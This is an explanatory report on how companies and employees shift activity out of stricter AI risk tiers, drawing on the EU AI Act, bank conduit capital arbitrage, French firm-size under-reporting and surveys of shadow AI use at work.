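# How users and developers route around stricter AI risk tiers

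## What risk tiers are and what it means to route around them

A risk tier is a category of AI systems, models or uses that carries its own set of duties, with heavier duties for higher risk. Legislators, employers and AI companies all sort AI into tiers because scrutiny takes time and money, and most uses of AI need little of it. But someone who faces heavy duties in one tier may carry on with much the same activity where the duties are lighter or absent. This is called displacement. A rule can lower risk wherever people follow it but still raise the total if enough of the activity moves somewhere riskier.

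The best-known legal risk tiers are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels, from prohibited practices such as social scoring down to minimal risk, and places software that sorts job applicants' CVs in the second-highest level, high risk. According to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a spam filter is in the lowest tier and has no particular obligations, while a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so anything companies do about them today is in anticipation. After a 2026 amendment, they apply to CV sorters and the other uses on the Act's list from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

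Southern Methodist University in Texas limits which data staff may use with each AI tool. Its *Using AI Tools with University Data* allows Microsoft Copilot Chat with restricted data, ChatGPT with private but not restricted data, Claude with public data only, and DeepSeek with none. The approvals for non-public data cover only the university's own editions of the tools, not personal accounts, which employees hold privately, outside the employer's contract, logging and data controls.

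AI companies sort their models into risk tiers by what the models can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

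These tiers are based on different things, which affects how a party can leave them. A seller can change a product's stated use by rewriting a brochure, and an employee can change accounts by logging out. A model's capability is harder to change, though a company has some control over how it measures that capability.

### Six responses to a stricter tier

A company that ranks job applicants with software may learn that the software now falls in a stricter tier. It can comply, or it can stop using the software and have people read the CVs. Its recruiters can switch to another tool, for instance by pasting CVs into a chatbot on their personal accounts. Using AI tools or accounts for work without the employer's approval or oversight is usually called shadow AI. The vendor can relabel the product as document search without changing anything else, or restructure by altering the software or the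 hiring process until the tier's definition no longer fits. The company can also hide what it is doing.

Relabelling and restructuring are forms of reclassification, which means moving an existing system to another tier by changing its label, description or design. Both also happen outside AI. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, describes how Pandora, an internet radio service, bought a terrestrial radio station to count as a mixed business and owe lower royalties. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which gave them plants with similar qualities that were not legally "genetically modified". Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the seed producers' response as a model for what AI firms might do.

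Restructuring is harder to judge than the other responses because it can appear to move a product into a lower tier without reducing its risk. If the vendor removes the ranking function and leaves a plain keyword search, the product may now belong in a lower tier, which is what the rule was meant to achieve. If the vendor keeps the ranking and has a recruiter approve every result without reading it, the risk is about the same as before. From outside, both look like redesigns that put the product in a lower tier.

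Moving to another tool is hard to stop in practice. Georgia Tech, a public university in Atlanta, forbids staff to use its equipment, credentials or email addresses to reach unapproved or personally licensed AI tools. It also forbids them to use unapproved tools for its work at all. An employer can check its own laptops for breaches of the first rule, but it mostly has to rely on employees to follow the second on their private phones.

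### Avoidance, evasion, avoision and honest disagreement

Lawyers call much of this regulatory arbitrage, which means restructuring an activity to get lighter legal treatment while its economic substance stays nearly the same. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, describes it as targeting the gap between a transaction's substance and its legal treatment. Pollman cites the tax scholar Victor Fleischer's example of a company that would be better run as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, and is otherwise the same company. Risk tiers invite this kind of arbitrage between jurisdictions, but also arbitrage within one jurisdiction, where only the activity's legal category changes.

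Routing around a risk tier can be lawful or unlawful. Avoidance reduces a burden by lawful means, while evasion breaks the law, usually with some concealment. The legal scholar Leo Katz coined "avoision" in 1996 for conduct that observers cannot confidently assign to either. The word has since come to mean conduct between the two that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. Yew and colleagues sort possible avoision of the AI Act by whether it targets the Act's scope, exemptions or categories. They list a behaviour only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs contrary to its intent and makes economic sense.

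The condition about intent is the weak one because laws often have more than one purpose. Yew and colleagues themselves say the AI Act aims both to protect people and to promote innovation. A firm that structures its work to fit the research exemption may defeat the aim of protecting people while promoting innovation, and whether that is avoision depends on which aim the critic considers more important.

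Some parties disagree about a system's tier without trying to avoid stricter rules. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act's criteria are often abstract and leave part of the risk assessment to the provider or the deployer, which are, roughly, the party that develops or brands a system and the party that uses it. Self-classification, in which the regulated party decides first which tier its own system belongs to, will produce disagreements even among people with nothing to gain. Even specialists count the Act's levels differently, with the Commission listing four and the 2026 paper listing three.

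Tax law has more experience with this and grades it by the taxpayer's state of mind. In a chart by Tax Policy Associates, a British non-profit, someone who carefully and honestly adopts a clever reading that the courts reject owes the tax and interest but no penalty. Carelessness adds civil penalties, and knowing dishonesty is a crime. Tax Justice Network's *Tax avoidance and tax evasion* draws a less clear line, since much so-called avoidance lies in a grey area until somebody challenges it in court. The uncertainty is greater under the AI Act, whose high-risk duties have yet to begin.

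A usable test for honest disagreement about a product's risk tier is whether the party would have chosen the same tier if both tiers were equally burdensome. Nobody can observe that directly, but it helps to know how the vendor described the product to customers before the rule existed and which tier people with no stake in the answer would choose.

### When moving pays

The incentive to leave a tier fits in one line. Let C be the compliance cost that a party saves by leaving, S the cost of switching, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. Moving pays when

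C > S + p × F.

In Fleischer's version, which Pollman quotes, planning is rational as long as the regulatory savings outweigh the added transaction costs. This version has no penalty term because it concerns lawful planning.

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, and fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. If switching is free and the fine is €35 million, a firm that saves €400,000 by moving comes out ahead only if the chance of detection is below about 1.1%. Both figures are maximums, and the top fine is for prohibited practices, not for a hiring tool in the wrong tier, so the real threshold could be much higher or lower. Avoision changes the calculation more, because there is no penalty if the firm's reading of the letter of the law holds, and p becomes the chance that a regulator or court rejects that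 reading. Yew and colleagues argue that this is attractive because high compliance costs push firms to avoid the requirements, while heavy fines push them to stay within the law's wording.

For an employee, all the quantities are smaller. C may be a few weeks' wait for approval, and S may be the minute it takes to log in to an account she already has.

The inequality compares moving with complying but leaves out stopping. Suppose compliance costs 50 and moving costs 40, including both the switch and the expected penalty. Someone who values a use at 30 stops, because both options cost more than that. Someone who values it at 80 moves, since moving leaves a net gain of 40 and complying leaves 30. If the cost of moving rises to 60, the second person complies instead. The displacement rate is the share of activity leaving the stricter tier that continues in a less governed one instead of stopping.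 It should therefore be high where people value the use highly and have a substitute available.

Pollman asks why companies do not engage in more arbitrage, given how many gaps the law has. Part of her answer is that a firm that relocates to escape one law must also accept the new country's other laws, its labour market and its investors, and that the public may react. In 2017 London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence, citing several failures of corporate responsibility, including the use of Greyball, a tool that companies in the Uber group had used elsewhere to evade enforcement. Uber regained a licence on appeal in 2018, for a shorter term than usual and after accepting an independent board over its British operations. The public can only react this way if it can see the manoeuvre, and it can see very little of what a recruiter does on a personal account.

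### Why displacement need not defeat a rule

A rule can work well even if it displaces some uses of AI. In a hypothetical example, an employer has 1,000 uses of AI, each carrying 10 units of risk, for a total of 10,000. A unit combines the probability of harm with its severity. After a stricter tier takes effect, 800 uses stay and comply, and their risk falls to 6 units each. The other 200 leave, and those that continue elsewhere carry 30 units each because nobody logs or checks them.

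| Displacement rate | Risk from uses that stay | Risk from uses that continue elsewhere | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 | 0 | 4,800 | −5,200 |
| 0.5 | 4,800 | 3,000 | 7,800 | −2,200 |
| about 0.87 | 4,800 | 5,200 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 10,800 | +800 |

Risk inside the tier falls by 5,200, with 3,200 coming from the uses that became safer and 2,000 from those that left. If all the uses that left continued elsewhere, they would add 6,000, so the break-even displacement rate is 5,200 / 6,000, or about 0.87. At half displacement, 100 uses continue at triple their old risk, and the rule still removes more than a fifth of the total risk.

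The result is sensitive to the inputs, and whether the stricter tier's duties accomplish anything gets less attention than it should. If the tier produces only paperwork, the 800 remaining uses stay at 10 units. The gain inside the tier then shrinks to 2,000 and the break-even rate drops to one third, so it takes much less displacement to make the rule a net loss. But if a displaced use carried 26 units or fewer instead of 30, even complete displacement could not make the rule a net loss.

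Climate policy has a related measure called carbon leakage, which the IPCC (2007), the UN's scientific panel on climate change, defines as the rise in emissions outside the countries taking action divided by the fall inside them. Leakage compares added harm with avoided harm, so break-even is always 100%. The displacement rate counts only how many uses moved, so judging whether the rule succeeded also requires knowing how risky those uses became. In the table, a displacement rate of 0.5 corresponds to leakage of 58%. The arithmetic also leaves out any benefits of the abandoned uses.

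### What evidence of displacement requires

Police forces face the same problem, since a patrol on one street may only send thieves to the next. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, a guide to evaluating police projects, calls for measuring crime before and after a project in three places: the target area, an area where crime might plausibly move, and a similar control area that the project could not have affected. In its worked example, crimes in the target area fall from 200 to 100. Crimes rise from 100 to 150 in one possible displacement area and fall from 75 to 50 in another, a spread of benefits beyond the target that the guide calls diffusion. The net result is 75 fewer crimes.

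The equivalent evidence for AI tiers would be data from before and after a stricter rule took effect, a comparison group that the rule did not cover, and a direct measure of the less governed tier. Research on bank capital rules comes closer to this than most research on AI.

A count of unapproved use doesn't show how much of that use a restriction caused. Suppose a survey finds that 40% of a company's staff use personal accounts for work, a year after the company restricted AI tools. If the figure was 45% before the restriction, personal use fell. Suppose instead that it was 25%, and that personal use at a similar company with no restriction rose from 25% to 38% over the same year. Then the spread of AI probably explains 13 points of the 15-point rise, and the restriction can account for about two.

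Use of the less governed tier is usually hard to measure because fewer people keep records there. An employer can count log-ins to its own edition of ChatGPT, but a drop in log-ins doesn't show whether employees stopped using AI or moved to another tool. The policing guide also warns that measuring displacement over too large an area hides real movement. For example, a few hundred recruiters who switch to personal accounts would be too few to notice in the total traffic of a popular chatbot.

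A study with all three elements can prove displacement. If the less governed activity exists and the timing fits, but the baseline or the comparison is missing, displacement is only suspected. Most claims about the AI Act are currently even weaker. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoision in response to the Act has been documented so far, and they rely on precedents such as the seed producers. Such precedents make a route plausible, but they can't be used to estimate a displacement rate.

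## Bank capital rules and firm-size thresholds

Two older cases of firms avoiding stricter regulatory categories are well documented. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks moved loans into vehicles that needed little capital. French companies have long tended to report 49 employees when reporting 50 would bring new duties. Neither case gives a clean displacement rate, but researchers could test the obvious rival explanations in both.

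### The boundary problem

While the crisis was under way, the economist Charles Goodhart argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that a rule that effectively constrains firms puts them at a disadvantage to rivals just outside it, so business moves to those rivals. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, which Goodhart co-wrote, gives the example of "narrow banks", which may hold only safe assets. Such banks earn less and so pay their depositors less. Savers would move their money to other institutions in good times and rush back in a panic, forcing those institutions to sell assets at low prices. On this account, displacement moves risk out of regulators' view and can also make the eventual crisis worse.

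Britain had a small version of this in the early 1970s. "Fringe banks", which operated outside the official controls, did much of the country's property lending. They collapsed along with the property market in autumn 1973. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the better ones, and a 1979 law extended regulation to all banks.

Goodhart explains why activity moves, and Victor Fleischer, whose definition of arbitrage Pollman borrows, explains who is able to move it. In the abstract of his article, in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), he writes that the rich, well-advised and politically connected avoid burdens that everyone else bears, typically through regulatory arbitrage. He also identified five constraints on the practice, which Pollman lists in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019): legal, professional, ethical and political constraints,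 and transaction costs. Transaction costs hardly restrain a large bank, because it can pay its lawyers once to design a structure and then use it for billions of dollars of loans.

### The same loans with a tenth of the capital

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Before the 2007–09 financial crisis, banks needed roughly $8 of capital for every $100 of assets at full risk weight. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studies a structure that let them hold much less.

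The bank set up and managed a conduit, a separate legal vehicle that bought loans and securities typically running for three to five years. The conduit paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, mainly to money market funds. This debt usually fell due within 30 days, so the conduit had to keep selling new paper to pay off the old. Investors regarded the paper as safe because the bank guaranteed it, and the capital charge depended on the kind of guarantee the bank gave.

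| Where $100 of loans sat (US rules) | Capital required |
|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, before the July 2004 rule | $0 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, under the July 2004 rule | $0.80 |

A credit guarantee required the bank to pay investors whatever happened to the loans, while a liquidity guarantee required it to pay only if the loans were not in default. Regulators therefore treated a liquidity guarantee as cover for a temporary shortage of buyers, not for bad loans. But banks defined default by slow-moving measures, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments, while the paper fell due within weeks. Investors could almost always get their money back before the loans counted as in default, so the bank carried nearly the same risk under either guarantee.

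Conduit paper outstanding in the United States grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, more than the value of outstanding Treasury bills. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors began refusing to renew their conduit paper. By December the total had fallen to $833 billion.

The banks bore nearly all the losses. Investors were repaid in full on 97.5% of the paper, and no investor with a liquidity guarantee suffered a default. Conduits did not publish their losses, so Acharya and colleagues assumed that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. On that assumption, the banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion and outside investors lost about $2 billion to $5 billion. These totals are rough, but the banks' share is about 97% at either loss rate.

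If the full charge had applied, the 30 largest bank sponsors would have needed another $69 billion of capital, about 6% of what they had. The proportion was much higher for some banks, such as Sachsen Landesbank, a German regional bank that would have needed 80% more capital. On 17 August 2007, it became the first bank to need a bailout.

### Did the capital rule cause it?

The timing of conduits' growth suggests that the rule mattered, though they might have grown without any arbitrage because credit was booming and money market funds wanted safe short-term debt. Growth stalled in late 2001, when American accounting standard-setters began to review such vehicles after the energy company Enron collapsed. It resumed in late 2004, after bank regulators had made the light treatment permanent. Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees then rose from $500 billion to $900 billion in under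 three years. There was no such rise among mortgage lenders and structured finance companies, which faced looser capital rules. They are only a rough comparison group, since their businesses differed from the banks' in other ways too.

Stronger evidence comes from a comparison of 126 large American and European banks between 2000 and 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their assets, which had more to gain from saving capital, made more use of liquidity-guaranteed conduits. Where the equity ratio was one standard deviation higher, use of these conduits was lower by about 40% of its average. Acharya and colleagues found no such relationship for credit-guaranteed conduits. This difference is hard to explain without the capital rule, because the two guarantees gave investors almost the same protection and differed mainly in how much capital banks had to hold against them.

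The official capital ratio, which regulators watched, had no statistically significant link to conduit use. Acharya and colleagues expected a weak link, because banks used conduits to keep that ratio up. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that a supervisor looking at the official ratio would have had little warning.

They also estimated what the arbitrage was worth. If shareholders want an extra 5% a year on their money, $8 of capital costs 40 cents a year. Two banks that disclosed their conduit fees earned about 10 cents per $100, so a conduit would have lost 30 cents a year at the full charge. At the $0.80 charge, capital costs 4 cents and the conduit makes 6. The difference in capital costs, C in the earlier inequality, was 36 cents per $100 per year, or $3.6 billion a year on a trillion dollars of loans.

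The same calculation makes displacement harder to estimate. If conduits lost money at the full capital charge, banks might never have held many of these assets under a uniform rule. The lighter charge may therefore have created new business as well as diverting existing business. A displacement rate counts only the diverted business, which Acharya and colleagues do not separate from the new.

In ordinary markets, people who trade on a price difference tend to close it, but Partnoy points out in volume 107 of the *Georgetown Law Journal* that the gap in regulatory arbitrage persists. He concludes that scholars should stop calling the practice "perfectly legal" and ask, among other things, whether the parties reasonably believed that their deal deserved lighter treatment. The conduits are hard to judge by this test because banks covered bad loans with a type of guarantee meant for another purpose,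 but could also point out that regulators had reviewed the treatment in 2004 and kept it.

### A counterexample from Spain and Portugal

Spain and Portugal required banks to hold the same capital for loans in a conduit as for loans on the balance sheet. A conduit was still a separate legal vehicle, but moving loans into one saved no capital, and Spanish and Portuguese banks sponsored no conduits.

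The boundary problem can easily become an argument against regulating at all. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, objects that people now use "regulatory arbitrage" for almost any legal avoidance, which encourages the view that all regulation is futile. Goodhart et al. reject that conclusion, but they suggest that a lack of avoidance may mean a rule is ineffective. Taken too far, this would make the theory impossible to refute, because any rule that caused no displacement could be dismissed as weak. The Spanish and Portuguese rule may be a counterexample, since it was stricter than its neighbours' and produced no conduits. But two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have saved capital in some other way.

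Displacement can also suit the regulator. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* reports that when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge London office project, British bank regulators were relieved because the lending went ahead but the risk sat with banks they did not have to rescue. With the conduits, by contrast, the lending left the bank's regulated balance sheet while the risk stayed with the bank.

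### French firms at 49 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council with its own budget, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Far more companies declare 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns. Economists call this kind of excess just below a threshold "bunching".

Bunching is useful because researchers can estimate a rule's effect from the firm-size data alone. Without the rule, firms with 49 employees should not be much more common than firms with 50, so the numbers of firms at sizes further from the threshold show roughly how many to expect near it. Suppose that pattern predicts 100 firms at 49 employees and 96 at 50, but the records show 160 and 50. The 60 extra firms at 49 are the estimate of how many the rule has kept at that size, at least on paper.

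*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost behind this pattern using tax data from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls with size along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. France has more firms than the line predicts just below the 50-employee threshold and fewer from there up to about 59 employees, after which the line resumes at a lower level. A one-off cost of crossing the threshold would explain the excess and the shortage but not the lower line, which implies a cost that grows with every worker. The paper estimates that this cost is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

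Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Most of the difference comes from unemployment. The estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and under other assumptions about how output grows as a firm adds workers, the implied tax ranges from 0.7% to 5.9%. The model also produces a negative fixed cost of crossing the threshold, worth almost one worker's annual wage. They suggest that the new reporting duties might help firms organise their work better, which is possible, but it isn't obvious that paperwork would have this effect.

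The main objection is that the reported headcounts may be wrong. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated each firm's size from social security records, which list every employee. The peak at 49 employees and the lasting drop above it both disappeared. Many firms seem to have kept declaring 49 employees after passing 50.

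French firms could understate their size without hiding any workers, by reporting all of them to social security and entering a lower number on the tax return, where a false headcount brought no tax penalty. Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but thought it unlikely to matter, since workers are hard to hide and France had 2,190 inspectors. Investment per worker also jumps near the threshold, which they took as a sign of real adjustment. Under-reporting could produce the same jump, because dividing a firm's investment by too small a headcount inflates the result.

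The companion brief *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of firms declaring too few employees rises from about 50% to 70% at the 50-employee threshold. Since half of firms under-report even where they gain nothing by it, the threshold accounts for the extra 20 points. The size of the errors is also consistent with deliberate under-reporting. Under-reporting by one becomes more common at exactly 50 employees, under-reporting by two at 51, and so on, each time bringing the declared figure to 49.

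Under-reporting appears to help firms avoid the duties that start at 50 employees. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumps from about 25% to 60% when *declared* size passes 49. Askenazy and colleagues explain that unions and employees can often find only the declared figure, and officials do not use other sources to enforce the duties. Causation could partly run the other way, since a firm that already has a council has less reason to under-declare.

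Garicano and colleagues maintain that their estimate holds up in payroll data, where they saw a smaller jump. But the rebuilt headcounts are better evidence of whether firms really stayed small, because they apply the tax form's own definition to records that employers find hard to manipulate. If the headcounts are right, most of the firms in the bulge left the stricter tier only on paper, without limiting their growth or complying with the tier's duties. That implies a displacement rate close to 1 among those firms. It also implies that the estimate of 3.4% of GDP is too high, because it assumes that firms above the line bear the full cost of the duties.

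### What made these cases measurable

Both rules drew a numerical line. The firm-size threshold is 50 employees, and the capital charge on a guarantee was either 8% or 0.8%. Some thresholds for AI models and exported chips are also numerical, but many AI tiers depend on what a system is for, so there is no scale on which to look for bunching.

Researchers had long, nearly complete records. Acharya and colleagues had rating reports on 938 conduits over nine years, and the French tax data covered about 2.2 million firms a year. Both datasets provided a baseline because they either began before the events researchers wanted to explain or included firms far from the threshold. By contrast, a company that sells hiring software has no duty to file a yearly return on how its customers use it.

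Researchers could also calculate what a conduit saved a bank from the capital charge and the return that shareholders expected, then check whether the banks with the most to gain used conduits most. The French rules did not state what they cost firms, so Garicano and colleagues had to infer the cost from the behaviour they were trying to explain, and under-reporting undermined that inference. Researchers needed a second record, kept for another purpose, to distinguish firms that stayed small from those that falsely reported doing so.

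## Workplace AI policies and the use of personal accounts

French companies left two records of their size, but an employee who pastes a document into her own ChatGPT account often leaves her employer no record. Researchers therefore rely on surveys and on the traffic that crosses company networks. Both sources show that unapproved use of AI at work is common, but they are much weaker evidence that employers' restrictions cause it.

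### Approved, restricted and banned tools

Employers commonly sort AI tools into three groups. Staff may use approved tools for most work, restricted tools only on certain conditions, and banned tools not at all. The conditions vary widely. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of how people see privacy when they use ChatGPT at work, lists several in its questionnaire: limits by department, mandatory training before access, a limit on how confidential a document may be, and a requirement to anonymise data. Southern Methodist University's rules, described earlier, set a confidentiality limit for each tool.

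Many employers enforce bans on AI tools by blocking their websites. Netskope, which sells software that monitors and filters companies' network traffic, found that 90% of organisations block some AI apps, and that the average organisation blocks ten. ZeroGPT, which checks text for signs of AI writing, is blocked most often, by 45% of organisations, and 43% block the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

A personal account may run the same model as the approved tool, but the employer's contract doesn't cover the account and the employer's data controls often don't reach it. SC Media's *Almost a quarter of the files workers upload to AI* explains that security teams often get usage logs from enterprise accounts but none from personal ones. Many free services also state that they train on customers' data, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). When an employee resigns, she keeps any contracts and deal notes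 in her personal chat history.

Approving an AI tool does little to control which version employees use. In a survey by the data-security company BlackFog (2026), 34% of respondents admitted using free versions of tools that their company had approved. These employees could truthfully tell a manager that they use an approved tool.

### Six figures that count different things

Estimates of how many workers use unapproved AI tools range from 27% to 80%. The low figure comes from a survey by the password-manager company 1Password, summarised in Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*, and the high figure comes from a survey by the security company UpGuard, covered by TechIntelPro. Most of the widely quoted figures fall between these, but they do not all measure the same thing.

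Netskope and Harmonic Security took their figures from customers' traffic. Harmonic's browser extension records employees' prompts, and the company's 2025 results appear in Watson's *ChatGPT drives bulk of enterprise generative AI data risk* (2026). BlackFog, the computer maker Lenovo and the news site Cybernews surveyed employees. Lenovo published its results in *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* (2026), and Cybernews's results appear in the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. The last figure is from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by MIT NANDA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab.

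| Source | Sample and date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netskope | Customers' traffic, October 2024 to October 2025 | AI users who use personal AI apps | 47%, down from 78% a year earlier |
| BlackFog | 2,000 UK and US staff at companies with over 500 employees, November 2025 | Staff who use AI tools their employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
| Lenovo | 6,000 staff in 12 countries at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, December 2025 and January 2026 | Staff who use AI outside the IT department's oversight | One-fifth to one-third |
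| Cybernews, in Journal of Accountancy | 1,003 employed US adults, August 2025 | Staff who use AI tools their company has not formally approved | 59% |
| Harmonic, in Watson | 22.4 million prompts from customers' staff, 2025 | Exposures of sensitive data that went through personal or free accounts | 17% |
| MIT NANDA | Interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, 2025 | Companies whose workers regularly use personal AI tools for work | Over 90% |

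Only BlackFog and Cybernews measured roughly the same thing, and they are ten points apart.

The MIT figure is probably the most misquoted. MIT NANDA claims that 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers from over 90% of companies regularly used personal tools for work. Fortune (2025) reported this correctly, but VentureBeat changed it to 90% of employees. If one worker's answer is enough for a company to count, the result depends heavily on how many workers the researchers asked at each company. A result of 90% of companies would imply that about 90% of workers use personal tools if the researchers asked one worker per company, but only about 10% if they asked 22, because the chance that at least one of 22 says yes would then be 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Elsewhere, MIT NANDA puts the share of knowledge workers who use AI tools personally at just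 over 40%.

Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, objects that the report discloses very little about its respondents or how it collected the data. He also points out that NANDA develops protocols for AI agents, which the report repeatedly promotes. He mainly disputes the claim that 95% of organisations get no return from AI, but the missing methodology is an equal problem for the 90% figure.

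Lenovo's headline has a similar fault. It calls 70% of enterprise AI "uncontrolled", but in the text 70% is the share of employees who use AI every week, and only "one-fifth" to "one-third" of employees use it outside IT oversight. Even that range may not measure rule-breaking. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that 22% said their employer provides no AI tools and 31% of AI users said their employer provides no training, which are suspiciously close to the two ends of the range. If Lenovo built the range from those answers, it describes people who lack employer-provided tools or training, many of whom may have broken no rule.

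### Unapproved does not mean banned

An employee might use an unapproved tool because she is defying a ban, because nobody has reviewed the tool yet, or because her employer has no AI policy. She is clearly getting around a restriction only in the first case. A slow review may also drive employees to unapproved tools, but the lack of a policy can't, because it leaves them no restriction to avoid.

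The Cybernews survey gives an upper limit on the size of the first group. In it, 10% of respondents said their company strictly prohibits unapproved AI, 23% said it has no official policy, 16% did not know whether it has one, and 16% said it actively encourages such use. Even if everyone under a strict ban broke it, they would make up about a sixth of the 59% who use unapproved tools, so roughly five-sixths or more of those users knew of no strict ban.

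Werner reports in *Shadow AI at Work* that 57% of employees using unapproved tools said their direct manager supported it, and 16% said their manager was indifferent. An employer's written policy may put a tool in one tier while the manager who assigns the work treats it as if it were in another. An employee who follows her manager in this situation has not hidden anything from the person she reports to, though the security department may not know she is using the tool.

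The sponsors have an interest in high numbers, which gives them a reason to define unapproved use broadly. Netskope, BlackFog and Harmonic sell products that monitor or protect company data, and Lenovo's press release presents a managed security service as the remedy. The data still has some value, and Netskope reported a large fall in the share of users on personal apps when it could have emphasized a more alarming result.

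Some of the exaggeration happens after a survey is published. BlackFog found that 58% of people using unapproved tools relied on free versions, but TechRadar's *Is 'Shadow AI' a threat to your business?* reported this as 58% of employees. Since 49% of respondents used unapproved tools, the correct share of all respondents is about 28%.

### What network records add

Network records don't depend on people remembering or admitting what they do, but they suggest much lower use than surveys do. Netskope found that 15% of people in the average organisation used AI apps in a given month, whereas 86% of BlackFog's respondents said they used AI for work at least weekly. Of the AI users Netskope observed, 47% used personal apps, which is roughly 7% of everyone whose traffic it could see.

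Part of the gap between 7% and 49% exists because an employer's traffic data does not include employees using their own phones and mobile connections. The samples also differ. BlackFog surveyed people at companies with more than 500 employees, and people who agree to answer questions about AI may be keener on it than their colleagues. Neither figure is a good estimate for the whole workforce.

Activity on a personal AI account isn't necessarily for work, even on a work laptop. Harmonic classified nearly two million minutes of AI sessions and found that 64.5% of activity on personal and free accounts was for business, so over a third was not. CIO Influence's *Employees Use Their Personal AI Accounts for Work 64% of the Time* is easy to misread as meaning that 64% of work with AI happens on personal accounts. In the same data, 45.6% of AI use for personal purposes took place on plans that the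 employer pays for.

Harmonic found company-sensitive material in 579,000 of the 22.4 million prompts. Surprisingly, most of these exposures went through tools that the business itself provided. Watson also reports that 87% of 98,034 sensitive instances went through the free version of ChatGPT. That 87% is almost certainly a share of the exposures on personal and free accounts alone, not of all exposures, because 98,034 is 17% of 579,000.

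Employees may simply send more work through approved tools, and the employer's contract and logs apply when they do, so this doesn't make those tools more dangerous. Harmonic's customers have also paid for AI monitoring, so they are probably more likely than most companies to provide an approved tool. Still, if an employer mainly worries about confidential data reaching AI companies, moving everyone to the approved tool would leave much of that worry unresolved.

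### How much use a ban displaces

None of these figures has the baseline and comparison group needed to prove displacement. To estimate a ban's effect, researchers also have to count the people who stopped using AI or never started. Suppose ten employees use a chatbot and their employer bans it. Six stop and four continue on their phones. A survey of unapproved use would count only the four who continued, which would make the ban look like a failure even though the displacement rate is only 0.4.

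The best evidence about workers who stop using AI or never start comes from Denmark. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI and linked their answers to official registers. By the end of 2023, 27% of these workers had used ChatGPT at work, according to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025). *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that many of those who had not used it named employer restrictions and a need for training as key barriers. If they answered truthfully, restrictions stop some use outright.

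These answers can't give a displacement rate. Someone who blames her employer's restrictions might not have used ChatGPT anyway, and someone who breaks a ban has a reason to say she doesn't use it. Humlum and Vestergaard studied the effect of chatbots on the labour market with two further surveys, in late 2023 and 2024, covering about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Data on that scale could in principle show how AI use changed after workplaces changed their policies.

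A far larger survey, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, asked workers directly about breaking rules. It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. KPMG advises companies on AI, but a university team led the work. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) reports that 44% of employees said they had used AI in ways that contravene policies and guidelines, while only 41% said their organisation had a policy on generative AI. The first figure may be higher because some employees broke older rules on confidentiality, or because the two percentages describe different groups of employees.

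The 44% is closer to a measure of rule-breaking than anything the vendors published, but it isn't a count of personal accounts, because putting restricted data into an approved tool would also violate policy. HRD's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reports that 57% of the survey's respondents globally were not open about using AI in their work, which may explain why employers underestimate the practice.

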